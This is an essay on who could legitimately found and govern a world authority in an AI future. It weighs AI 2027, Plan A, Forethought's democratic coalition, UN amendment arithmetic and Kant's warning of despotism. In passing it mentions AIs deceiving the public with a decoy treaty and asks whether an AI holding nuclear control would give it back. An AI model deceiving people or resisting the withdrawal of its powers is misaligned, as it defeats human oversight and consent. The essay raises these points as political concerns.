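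Rousseau remarks that finding the best rules for a society would take a "superior intelligence", one that understood all the human passions and felt none of them. A superintelligence might be well suited to drafting those rules, but Rousseau wanted the drafter to have no power, because he feared that a lawgiver who also commanded people would bend the laws to suit himself. His favourite example is Lycurgus, who gave up the throne of Sparta before giving it laws. In *AI 2027*, the AIs that draft the treaty also design the machine that enforces it. A scenario closer to Rousseau would have the AI publish a draft and take no further part until people had voted on it. Deception would still be a concern, because Rousseau's lawgiver wins the vote with a pious lie. The decoy treaty is accepted in more or less the same way, and a superintelligence could lie much more convincingly than Lycurgus.

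The other half of the difficulty is deciding who votes. A vote can't settle who belongs to the people, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In Ireland in 1918, for example, the result of even an honest vote on independence would have depended on which areas were included. A party that wanted independence won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in that year's general election. A vote across the whole United Kingdom would probably have gone against independence, as would a vote in the six north-eastern counties alone, though two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had nationalist majorities.

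The philosopher Robert Goodin took up the problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Giving a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects is intuitive but circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. Goodin avoids the circularity by including everybody who could possibly be affected by anything the voters might take up. This would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly every question, which many people find absurd for local matters such as a village car park.

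Deciding who should have a say is easier for a world state than for any other, because the decision affects every human being and there is no border to dispute. But it still has to be settled how the votes are counted. If everybody votes in one constituency, India and China have about 35 per cent of the voters between them, and a nation of two million has almost no influence. If peoples vote separately, somebody has to draw up the list of peoples, and the United Nations list of 193 leaves out Taiwan, with 23 million. A scenario set after AGI may also include digital minds, and someone will have to decide whether they can vote.

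In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee considers whether the AI's specification could balance everyone's interests equally. Its members ask whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing things to do. In the meantime, only the committee members' own interests count.

### Nine states out of thirteen

If no government is founded entirely legitimately, it is useful to ask what can make up for the defects. The United States Constitution is a good case to study because its framers broke the existing rules and it was accepted anyway.

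Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the thirteen states, any change needed the approval of every state's legislature. Congress called a convention in 1787 only to revise the Articles. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, and they had special conventions ratify it rather than the state legislatures. James Madison defended this in the *Federalist* essays, arguing that it was absurd to leave the fate of twelve states to the whims of a thirteenth. He meant Rhode Island, which hadn't sent any delegates.

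So legality can't explain why people accepted the result. I think the ratification process mostly does. The text was public for months before most of the conventions voted, and newspapers published many attacks on it. Voters elected delegates specifically to decide whether to ratify it. Opponents could win, and in some states they did. North Carolina's first convention declined to ratify. Rhode Island held a popular vote that went 2,711 to 239 against, though many supporters boycotted it. Neither state had joined when the new government began operating in 1789.

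Opponents of the constitution also won concessions. In Massachusetts, where the vote was 187 to 168, supporters won over doubters by agreeing to recommend amendments, and by 1791 the country had a Bill of Rights. Opponents could also take office under the new constitution. James Monroe voted against it in Virginia in 1788 and became president in 1817.

The American founding was still not a model of consent. Nearly a fifth of the people in the 1790 census were enslaved and had no say, and neither did almost all women or the Native nations whose land was at stake. Rhode Island ratified by 34 to 32 after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade. The founding therefore earned acceptance only among the people who were asked. That is less than a right to rule, but far more than the federation in *AI 2027* has, since the public there reads a decoy and opponents have no convention where they could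 win a vote.

The comparison also makes the founding of any world government look better than it would be. Virginia, the largest of the thirteen states, had about a fifth of the population and no means of disarming the others. A state that refused to ratify in 1788 faced twelve neighbours much like itself, while one that refused the owner of a superintelligence would face something far more powerful than itself. The freedom to refuse was a large part of what made the American votes meaningful.

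### A hundred and twenty-nine states out of 193

A writer who wants a lawful founding may turn to the United Nations. In principle, an amendment to its Charter could give the organisation power to inspect laboratories or ban a line of research. Two thirds of the 193 members, or 129 states, must adopt the amendment in the General Assembly. As many must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

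The share of the world's population living in 129 countries depends on which countries they are. The figures below add up the UN's population estimates for 2024, when the world had about 8.16 billion people.

| Group of states | Number | People | Share of the world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest two thirds | 129 | 0.71 billion | 9% | enough states, but no permanent member |
| The five permanent members and the 124 smallest others | 129 | 2.66 billion | 33% | the amendment passes |
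| The largest third | 64 | 7.4 billion | 91% | too few states |
| The smallest 65, refusing | 65 | 0.08 billion | 1% | they block it |

Without the vetoes, governments representing 9 per cent of humanity could rewrite the rules for the other 91. The vetoes raise the minimum to about a third, and more than half of the people in that third live in China. India could vote no and lose. In the other direction, the 65 smallest states could stop a plan that nearly all of humanity wanted, and so could any one of the five permanent members by itself. (These shares count people by where they live. Whether a government's ratification can speak for them is another matter.)

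An amendment also binds every member once it is in force, including those that voted against it, whereas the American constitution bound only the states that ratified it. In 1945 the drafters of the Charter put on record that a member might leave if it could not accept an amendment. But leaving would give a country little protection from a body that now has the power to come in and inspect.

The vetoes may make such an amendment hopeless. The members have used the procedure only to enlarge two of the UN's councils. The first time, in 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council but ratified the change within two years, so a great power that opposes an amendment at first may still accept it later. However, giving up control of its laboratories would be a much larger concession than giving up some seats. A scare like the near-war in *Peace Through Prophecy*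 might make the great powers somewhat more willing to do it.

Perhaps for this reason, writers who like treaties often propose one between two countries instead of all 193. The Delhi Accords in that story are a bargain between the superpowers, and Plan A, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, centres on a joint AI regulatory regime with China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A pact between Washington and Beijing is far easier to imagine than 129 ratifications. However, the two governments rule about 22 per cent of the world's people. They can agree to whatever they like between themselves, but if they then enforce it on everyone else, the founding has the consent of only two states out of 193, a much smaller share than the Philadelphia convention required.

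### What exists at the end of 2026

No existing body has reached even that point. On 16 July 2026, 29 states including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan agreed to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists cooperation and global governance among its aims but mentions no power to inspect or punish. WAICO had 38 founding members when China became the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, but The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country signed at the founding. China and the United States have also started a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to both governments' statements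 quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six American technology companies signed on 29 September, is a voluntary agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it that month as an accord to "self-police". None of these is a world authority, because WAICO's members joined by choice and the strongest AI power stayed out, the dialogue commits two governments to talking, and the accord doesn't bind any state.

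## Checking who decides and who can overrule them

In *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and everybody lives. *AI 2027* doesn't explain how the committee's members were chosen, or how the public could have removed the four who voted the other way. Even a perfectly fair founding would leave the question of removal open, because an authority also has to handle routine disagreements among its members.

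### Five questions for any authority

1. Who votes? ("Humanity" is too vague, since humanity has never filled in a ballot paper.)
2. How much does each vote weigh?
3. Which matters do the voters decide, and which belong to somebody else?
4. What may the authority not do, even if most of the voters want it to?
5. How can people remove the officials, and how can they end the authority itself?

A vote's official weight can overstate its influence. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. The other five members had either two or four votes each, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. Luxembourg could change the result only if they added up to 11, so its vote never affected whether a Commission proposal passed.

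Whether rulers can be removed also depends on more than the written rule. An elected government that loses usually leaves, partly because its officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. A board whose soldiers are robots would have less reason to fear disobedience.

### An answer from 1948

Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee of scholars at the University of Chicago set out to write a constitution for the world. Robert Hutchins, who ran the university, chaired the committee, which published the *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in 1948. No state adopted the draft, but it shows what a full answer to the question of who decides and who can overrule them looks like.

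Under the draft, the people of the world elect a Federal Convention with one delegate for every million inhabitants, or about 8,200 delegates today. A state with between 100,000 and a million people gets one delegate, and smaller states vote together with a neighbour. The Convention elects a President for a single six-year term and a Council of 99 to make the laws. Each of nine regions supplies nine councillors, and the other eighteen can come from anywhere. The world government keeps the peace, settles disputes between states, controls weapons and collects taxes, among other tasks. The states keep any power that the constitution neither gives to the world government nor forbids to them.

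The drafters also wanted someone to speak for minorities who are repeatedly outvoted. The Convention elects a Tribune of the People to do this, and the job goes to the candidate who comes second.

Suppose this government sends inspectors into a laboratory in Argentina, and the people there think the inspection is a pretext for stealing their research. They can complain to the Tribune, who may take up their case against the government. Their councillors can question the Chancellor, who leads the President's cabinet. If fifty councillors vote no confidence in the Chancellor twice, at least three months apart, the whole cabinet must resign.

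The Argentines may find three months rather long. A critic could also object that a region gets nine guaranteed seats whether it has 100 million people or a billion. But she can point to the article she dislikes and propose a better one, which most readers of hopeful scenarios can't do.

### Plan A and its Consortium

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes the future in much more detail than most scenarios do. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

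The two governments agree to control the supply of advanced chips, let each other's inspectors into data centres and publish all new AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, put the chance of something like this at 5 to 20 per cent, according to the introduction to his interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The agreement would begin with two countries and eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or helps make chips.

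The scenario calls the resulting group of governments the Consortium. It decides that AIs released to the public should be bad at AI research, and in the mid-2030s it pauses AI progress at roughly the level of the best human experts. The participating countries also limit their economic growth to one doubling a year. These decisions would affect nearly everyone on Earth, so it matters a great deal who makes them.

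The scenario's clearest example is set in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on "continual learning", which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. Chinese regulators aren't worried, but American regulators want a ban because they approve each model by studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning could later become something they never studied. The two presidents take up the dispute. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if America adopts it too. The scenario's general rule is that the world bans a training practice if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe.

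So nations vote, and each vote is weighted by the nation's clout. But nobody can look up a nation's clout in advance. Suppose that America has 45 per cent of it, China 35 per cent and everyone else 20 per cent. To pass a ban that China opposes, America needs the support of nations holding a little over a quarter of everyone else's clout. If America's share is really 51 per cent, it can pass the ban without them. In a phone call between presidents, they can only find out which is true by seeing who gives in.

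Accounts differ on the position of other countries. In the scenario, "nations" make up the majority, and some of them have a special role. America puts its new data centres in Mongolia, and China puts its own in Canada, according to passages quoted in an unofficial *Executive summary*. Each side chooses a place where its rival could easily seize the machines. If the deal collapses, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China destroys them first. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Both superpowers would lose much of their computing power, which should discourage either from breaking the deal. The hosts get money, jobs and a share of the AI economy, but it isn't clear whether they also get a vote on when to start the seizures.

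Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario but is not a co-author, gives only his own opinion on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He says the other countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in exchange get data centres, access to the AIs and some of the wealth. He calls including them "a nice gesture", because he thinks no other country can do much with AI anyway.

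Kokotajlo seems to want a more generous arrangement. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, he said that power was about to concentrate in the United States, and that a few trailing Chinese companies were "cold comfort" to India. He wants several countries to catch up with the leaders, and inspectors from countries like Singapore and Switzerland to work alongside the American and Chinese ones. An Indian company at the frontier would give India more influence, but India would still have to use it against two founding powers that together have about a fifth of the world's people and can settle a question between themselves.

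The plan's format causes part of the confusion. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, objects that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A Consortium in which many democracies have influence could be either. If it is a goal, someone still has to explain why China would agree to a body in which democracies could outvote it.

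### What happens when the presidents disagree

The first objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, is that the plan has plenty of detail about how each superpower could destroy the other's computing power, but almost none about how they would settle a disagreement before that point. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can do to each other in a dispute. The reviewer asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" if the procedure is for two presidents to threaten each other.

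Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had got it right. He invited the reviewer to propose a better arrangement. He argued that governments would be better off than they are now even if they had to improvise case by case, because they would at least see each other's research.

The reviewer replied that signing the deal would add a definite risk to the vague one a Chinese or American leader already faces from AI, because his greatest rival could then wreck a large part of his economy at any time and for any reason. If China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China might sign the deal, trigger the destruction on purpose and come out ahead. Nuclear deterrence also has the advantage that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas the equivalent warning about AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

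This exchange establishes that Plan A as written has no procedure for deciding disputes between the superpowers. Kokotajlo defends this gap without claiming to have filled it. His comparison with the present is fair, since governments that can inspect each other's laboratories have less reason to panic. But it is still unclear whether the superpowers would sign. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a consortium that exposes their research.

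The reviewer goes too far in suggesting that any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission to discuss suspected breaches of their new treaty on missile defences. Both used it, even though neither could outvote the other. The Consortium could have a similar rule. When one superpower objects to a training method, everyone might stop using it for 90 days while experts from third countries publish a report. The ban would then lapse unless both governments renewed it. The presidents could still argue, but a company in Bangalore would know who was deciding and when the decision was due.

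A written procedure is not enough either. The reviewer's example of a good one is the World Trade Organization's dispute system. It worked for more than twenty years, but the United States had enough power to disable it by blocking new appointments to its appeals body. Since December 2019, that body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a country that loses a case can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

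### Whether Plan A has a central planner

Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, criticizes Plan A as an "administrative utopia". He thinks a small elite would decide which research to permit, limit the world's computing power and robots, and give governments the tools for repression. The AI Futures Project quotes and answers him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

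The project's writers reply that they propose no central planner or nationalised companies. Private firms would work out how to make AI safe, while regulators banned only the most obviously dangerous research. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own firms, and the others could check that it was doing so. More companies, in more countries, would work at the frontier than do now.

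The literal charge that Plan A has a planner is wrong, because nobody in it decides what everybody should produce. But a world authority doesn't need a planner. If Washington and Beijing agree to ban a line of research "everywhere" and control the chips it needs, they are a world authority on that matter, even if they coordinate only by phone between two offices.

Krier's better argument is that the inspectors would look for governments that cheat on the deal, when they should also worry about governments that abuse it. The project answers that the American government can already see into data centres, take control of companies under the Defense Production Act and block exports, and asks how Plan A gives it more power than it already has. This may persuade an American worried about Washington, but probably not an Indian company. The United States can already hinder that company's research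 by withholding chips, but no agreement between Washington and Beijing currently forbids the research itself.

Kokotajlo relies mainly on openness to prevent abuse. He told Lawfare that regulators are few and that companies may be able to buy or capture them. If all the research is public, outside experts can notice when a regulator punishes one company and spares another for doing the same thing. He also asks how the Supreme Court could stop a president from misusing AIs if the judges can't find out what the AIs are doing. Openness would help a great deal in a country where courts and voters can act on what they learn. A Kenyan who finds proof that the Consortium has treated Kenya unfairly can publish it, but she can't vote against the people responsible.

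One commenter under the review takes this worry further, arguing that any plan that limits the power of the governments carrying it out has a similar version without the limits, which those governments would prefer. They might, for example, keep the deal and drop the privacy protections. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, are much less bad than one global dictator. That is true, but being better than a global dictator is a low standard for people who have no vote in any of those governments.

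### Last-resort powers after 2040

Late in the scenario, people hand control to AIs "once we're certain the AIs are fully aligned", according to the *Executive summary*. This leaves unclear who "we" are. Two presidents might be certain while the Indian regulator had doubts, and the condition doesn't specify whether her doubts count.

Alexander expects people to hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI around 2040 and keep the "policy layer". In his account, an American president or a Chinese leader would still run the country day to day, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles. If somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch them for no reason, it would refuse. AIs would also have a large say over when superintelligence is built. If they thought they needed until 2100 to build it safely, Alexander would let them take that long.

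The division is hard to apply when an order falls near the line. Suppose a president postpones an election by six months because floods have destroyed a third of the polling stations. This could be a sensible policy or the beginning of a coup. If the AI classifies the order, it decides where the policy layer ends, and the president has only the powers it leaves her. A scenario could instead have a court classify such orders and the AI follow its rulings. Then the reader would know who has the last word, and could ask how the judges were appointed.

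Alexander also imagines that each country with AIs would give them its own values, or let companies and individuals do so, and that the AIs would settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". This again weights by clout, but no human can follow the bargaining. A country without its own AIs doesn't appear to take part.

Whether an AI may hold such powers is a separate question from how to take them back. To answer the second question, a writer has to include a body that can withdraw the missiles from the AI, and give some reason to think the AI would comply.

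### A coalition of democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar are more definite about who votes. In Forethought's note, they choose the coalition of democracies, with its fixed, weighted votes and an interim term like Intelsat's.

MacAskill and Hadshar give reasons for both fixing and weighting countries' votes. If every person had a vote, a country could gain power by growing its population, which may become very easy with digital citizens, artificial wombs and robots to raise children. If every country had one vote, small countries would have far too much power. MacAskill and Hadshar estimate that in around 100 countries each person would have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Among members of the United Nations, the number of such countries is nearer 60, but their point still holds. Weighted votes would also make it easier for the United States to accept the arrangement.

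Leaving out the rest of the world needs a stronger defence. The most practical argument offered for it is that the United States is unlikely to accept global democracy. If its partners push too hard for that, the United States may build AGI alone, leaving everyone else without a vote. This is a good reason for a smaller coalition, provided the prediction about the United States is right.

MacAskill and Hadshar's second argument is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is "only an order of magnitude". The second figure is roughly right for a large coalition. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 1.1 billion people in total, and the world has about seven times as many. For a coalition of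 300 million, the factor is 27. For a coalition of 100 million, the number used in the first comparison, it is 80, or almost two orders of magnitude.

The larger problem is the scale itself. MacAskill and Hadshar use it to measure moral diversity, which makes some sense because the second hundred million people will hold many of the same views as the first. But the people outside the coalition are not a random sample, since the list above leaves out India, China and all of Africa. The scale is also a poor guide to who deserves a vote. Taking the vote away from nine in ten Americans would be a loss of just one order of magnitude too.

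Their third argument is that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. They write that in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The description fits a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. But in Pew's median country, 26 per cent approved of a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts, and 15 per cent approved of military rule. Even if nobody approved of both, these add up to only 41 per cent, so 64 per cent can hardly describe a typical country.

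It could still be right as a share of the combined population of the 24 countries. India has about two fifths of that population, and around two thirds of Indians approved of a strong leader, with slightly more approving of military rule. But India is the world's largest democracy, so the coalition would need some principle other than democracy to justify leaving it out, and including it would raise the 31 per cent steeply. The survey also left out China, whose people would make up about a sixth of a global electorate.

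Pew asked about each system separately, so respondents did not have to choose between dictatorship and democracy. In most of the countries, large majorities also approved of representative democracy. The survey shows that many people would tolerate a strongman at home, but it is weak evidence about how they would vote on a world government, particularly one led by a strongman from another country.

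### Three ways to count the votes

An example with three states shows what Forethought's fixed weights would and wouldn't prevent. State A has 300 million people, B has 100 million and C has 10 million. B grants citizenship to digital minds, and its population doubles every year while the others stay the same size. After two years B has 400 million citizens, and after ten it has 102.4 billion, more than twelve times today's world population.

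| Rule | When | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | always | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One person, one vote | at the start | 73.2% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| One person, one vote | after two years | 42.3% | 56.3% | 1.4% |
| One person, one vote | after ten years | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.01% |
| Fixed weights | always | 73.2% | 24.4% | 2.4% |

If every person has a vote, B takes over before the end of the second year without breaking a rule. The new citizens don't need to be real people in any deep sense, because B decides whom to register. Someone outside B would have to check the registrations, and would be very powerful as a result.

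If every state has a vote, B gains nothing by growing. At the start, though, each person in C already has 30 times the voting power of a person in A, and after ten years has 10,240 times that of a citizen of B. B can also cheat in another way, by splitting into fifty states. (In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained seats in the United Nations for Ukraine and Belarus as well as its own, so this is hardly a futuristic trick.)

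Fixed weights stop both manoeuvres, but they make votes more unequal as B's population grows. After two years each person in A has four times the vote of a citizen of B, and after ten years 1,024 times. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the weights could become very disproportionate. If the new digital citizens are people with interests of their own, the rule that prevents a takeover also leaves about 102 billion of them with almost no say.

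A softer rule could count only some of the growth. If it counted at most 2 per cent a year, B would count as 122 million people after ten years, and its share would rise from 24 to 28 per cent. B would still have some reason to welcome new citizens, but very little reason to create them just to increase its share.

However, another problem exists from the first day, even without digital minds. With fixed weights and a simple majority, A wins every vote forever, and B and C, like Luxembourg, have votes that never change the result. If a decision needs three quarters of the votes, A has to find a partner. C's 2.4 per cent then counts for exactly as much as B's 24.4 per cent, because either is enough to bring A to three quarters.

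Intelsat had much the same problem. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes, so on important matters it also needed the support of others with at least 12.5 per cent. Under that rule, state A could do nothing important without state B, but state C would again have no influence.

These thresholds protect B and C only if the thresholds themselves are hard to change. If A can amend the rules by a simple majority, it can remove the requirement for a partner and then govern alone.

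## Testing a world state against Kant's warning of despotism

A majority that can rewrite its own rules could legally turn a world government into a tyranny. The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant worried more broadly that a government of the whole Earth would tend toward despotism because of its reach, and opponents of world government have relied on him ever since. His warning takes up only a few sentences in three works, and he worded it differently each time.

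### Law, despotism and collapse

In "Theory and Practice" (1793), Kant expects constant war to drive states into a common constitution, even against their will, just as violence eventually drives people without a government to accept common laws. But he warns that this kind of universal peace might endanger freedom even more than war does, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", as he says had already happened in states that grew too large. In that case, he thinks states should form a federation without a single head, under a law of nations they have agreed on.

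Kant gives his reasons two years later, in a supplement to *Perpetual Peace*. He argues that states should stay separate, even with the constant risk of war, rather than have one power outgrow the others and absorb them into a universal monarchy. Laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, he says, and the result is a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy.

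A government too weak to apply its laws can still be despotic in the sense Kant uses in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He calls a government republican if the people who carry out the laws are separate from those who make them, and despotic if the ruler does both and treats the public will as his own. Suppose the law caps the grain tax at a tenth of the harvest, but a governor lives four weeks' travel from the capital and nobody will come to check on him. He can take a fifth from the villages he dislikes, which leaves the farmers at his mercy despite the law.

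The collapse into anarchy would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but it would also end the despotism and let somebody try again. Kant was describing empires that eventually collapsed, so a world despotism that never collapsed would be worse than the one he warned about.

In the "Doctrine of Right" (1797), Kant objects to a world state's size without mentioning despotism. He argues that a state of nations covering too much land couldn't govern it or protect each member, and that dividing it into several such bodies would bring back war. He concludes that perpetual peace is unachievable, although states have a duty to keep moving closer to it. For this purpose he recommends a permanent congress of states that, unlike the American union, its members could dissolve at any time.

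### Why Kant settles for a league

Despite all this, Kant says that reason demands a world republic. States have no court above them, so each judges its own case, and a war shows only which side is stronger. A peace treaty ends one war but leaves states free to look for a pretext for the next. Individuals get out of this condition by submitting to enforced public laws, and Kant sees no other reasonable way out for states. He thinks they should form a growing state of nations that eventually includes everyone. But they don't want to, so he proposes a league instead, a "negative surrogate" that holds off war without removing the danger.

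Many readers find this inconsistent. Kant wrote "Theory and Practice" to attack the excuse that an idea may be right in theory but useless in practice, yet he seems to use it here. The political writer Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that such a league would achieve nothing, because states honour a voluntary treaty only until one of them has both the will and the power to break it.

In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld defends Kant against both charges. On her reading, the league is the first step toward a world federation that can enforce its laws, and states must take every step voluntarily. Kant thinks even a bad state is an improvement for people without a government, because they have no laws to lose. Citizens of an existing state already have laws, perhaps ones they made themselves. If strong states had a right to force weak ones into a federation,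 they would set the terms and could abolish a small republic's parliament.

If the risk of despotism were the only objection to a world state, a group of well-behaved republics could annex a dictatorship for its people's own good. Kleingeld replies on Kant's behalf that people may want to be rid of their dictator without wanting to join a particular federation on somebody else's terms. She contrasts this with Thomas Carson's 1988 proposal that the great powers need only agree on a world state, since they could then compel the other nations to join. The American and Chinese governments in *AI 2040: Plan A* would be doing what Carson proposed if they enforced their deal on everyone else.

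She answers Gentz by arguing that a league gives states a permanent place to bring their complaints, and that mediation can prevent some wars and shorten others. States that spend less on fighting can spend more on schools and political reform. More of them then become republics, which makes peace easier to keep, and their citizens may eventually want the federation. Kant once guessed that this would take thousands of years, but a scenario that ends in 2045 needs it to happen by then.

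### Whether the warning covers a voluntary federation

If Kleingeld is right, Kant's warning of "soulless despotism" applies to an empire in which one state has absorbed the others, not to a federation that nations join freely. The warning would still apply to the federation in *AI 2027*, because it is under "obvious U.S. control".

Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant's warning applies to every world state. In the eighteenth century, "universal monarchy" could mean any supreme power entitled to intervene in every state's affairs, whether or not it had a monarch. Kant also accepted that most states began in violence, so he can't have thought that a violent origin determines how a state later governs. Fang attributes the danger to what a world state would lack after its founding.

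One thing it would lack is an attentive public. Kant didn't trust a constitution to restrain rulers by itself. He relied on citizens who understand politics and dare to object, and he called free speech the sole safeguard of the people's rights. Citizens join political arguments partly for honour and partly from self-interest, and both motives weaken when the decisions are abstract and the officials are on another continent. Fang cites a review which found that people take less part in politics in larger communities. However, the review was about municipalities, and it is a long way from a large town to a planet. In India's 2024 general election, about two thirds of an electorate of nearly a billion voted. (Voting every five years is admittedly easier than keeping an eye on a ministry.)

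The world state would also lack rivals. In 1786 Kant wrote that the danger of war was the only thing still moderating despotism. He thought that a ruler with dangerous neighbours needs wealth to keep the state strong, and that people produce wealth only if they have some freedom. Someone who ruled the whole world could let it stagnate without fearing an invasion.

Each reading has some support in the texts. Kleingeld's fits the 1795 passage better, since Kant describes one power outgrowing the rest. But in 1793 he sees the danger in universal peace under a single head, without mentioning conquest, and his 1797 objection about size would apply to a voluntary federation too. Other scholars differ from both. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) treats the voluntary league as right in principle and rejects the idea that it is only a stage. Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, reads even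 Kant's earlier plan as voluntary, whereas Kleingeld finds in it a federation with the power to coerce. Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations?*, blames Kant for stating his position so vaguely.

The dispute matters most for the scenario that looks best, in which every nation has freely joined a federal republic. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant would welcome this republic, but on Fang's he would ask what kept it free a century later, when nobody remembered the vote to join and no foreign country was left to compare it with.

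### What Rawls, Arendt and Walzer add

John Rawls brought the warning into modern political philosophy in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He says he follows Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples fought for autonomy. Kant expected despotism first and then collapse, whereas Rawls treats them as alternatives. Rawls also adds a cause of the strife, peoples' desire to govern themselves even if their rulers are competent.

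Rawls uses "world government" to mean a regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have, so his objection doesn't rule out a world authority with narrower powers. His own ideal is a society of independent peoples, including some that are decent but not liberal, who cooperate through shared organisations. He thinks they would have no reason to fight each other.

Kleingeld objects that Rawls can't rely on Kant's conclusion, since on her reading Kant rejected only the empire. She also points out that peaceful, law-abiding peoples can still disagree. If the shared organisation can settle their disputes and enforce its ruling, it is turning into the federation that Rawls wanted to avoid, but if it can't, the disputes stay unsettled. For example, two well-governed democracies might disagree about whether a new AI system is safe to release, each with good scientists on its side,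 and they couldn't work out which side was right through goodwill alone.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had a different reason for fearing a world state. In a 1957 essay on her former teacher Karl Jaspers, she wrote that a single sovereign power over the whole Earth, with a monopoly of violence and no other sovereign to check it, would be a nightmare of tyranny and the end of political life as people know it. For her, a citizen is "a citizen among citizens of a country among countries". Her own life shows why it matters that there are other countries. She fled Germany in 1933, the French interned her in 1940, and she reached New York in 1941. Her objection applies even to a world state with an excellent constitution and a government that behaves well, because its citizens would have no other country to go to.

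Michael Walzer's objection applies even to a world government that always behaves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the homogeneity argument. A world government might be so strong and pervasive that it wore away distinct cultures and communities that are valuable in themselves. A single school curriculum and official language might be enough to do this after a few generations, without officials persecuting anyone. Kant had relied on differences of language and religion to keep states apart, and Walzer fears that merging the states could erase those differences. In "Governing the Globe" (2000), he prefers a mix of states, regional unions, a stronger United Nations and many civic associations.

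His argument is weaker against a federation that leaves schools and languages to its members. It must also account for the many languages that today's separate states have suppressed within their own borders.

### The defenders of a world state

After 1945, defenders of world government were mostly concerned about the atomic bomb. In a survey of the debate, Tanyi attributes renewed interest in the idea to the threats of climate change, global injustice and nuclear war.

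Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, thinks a world state will develop whether or not people now want one. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), he argues that improving weapons make war between states more and more destructive, while people and states struggle to have others recognise them as equals. This recognition is secure only under a common order that can enforce it. He therefore expects the world to move from a system of states, through collective security, to a single authority with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. He thinks a world empire wouldn't last, because its subjects would keep fighting for recognition until it fell.

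*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) treats Wendt's article as a sign that the subject has returned to mainstream scholarship. But the legal scholar Eric Posner, quoted in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, put Wendt in a very small minority and said that a world government at least a century away has no relevance in the short term. United Nations membership has also grown from 51 states to 193, which fits poorly with Wendt's view of where history is going. Even if he were right, that would not show that a world government would be good.

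If a child in Malawi matters as much as one in Denmark, Luis Cabrera argues in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004), rich countries owe her a good deal. But each government answers to its own voters and has strong reasons to put them first. Cabrera concludes that people need democratic institutions above the state, and ultimately a world state, to ensure that rich countries meet this obligation. In *Global Democracy* (2008), Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that peace and the environment also require a world government, with a world parliament that people elect directly. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he argues that the first world government may have to be a despotism, with democracy following later. His case therefore depends on Kant's expectation that despotisms don't last.

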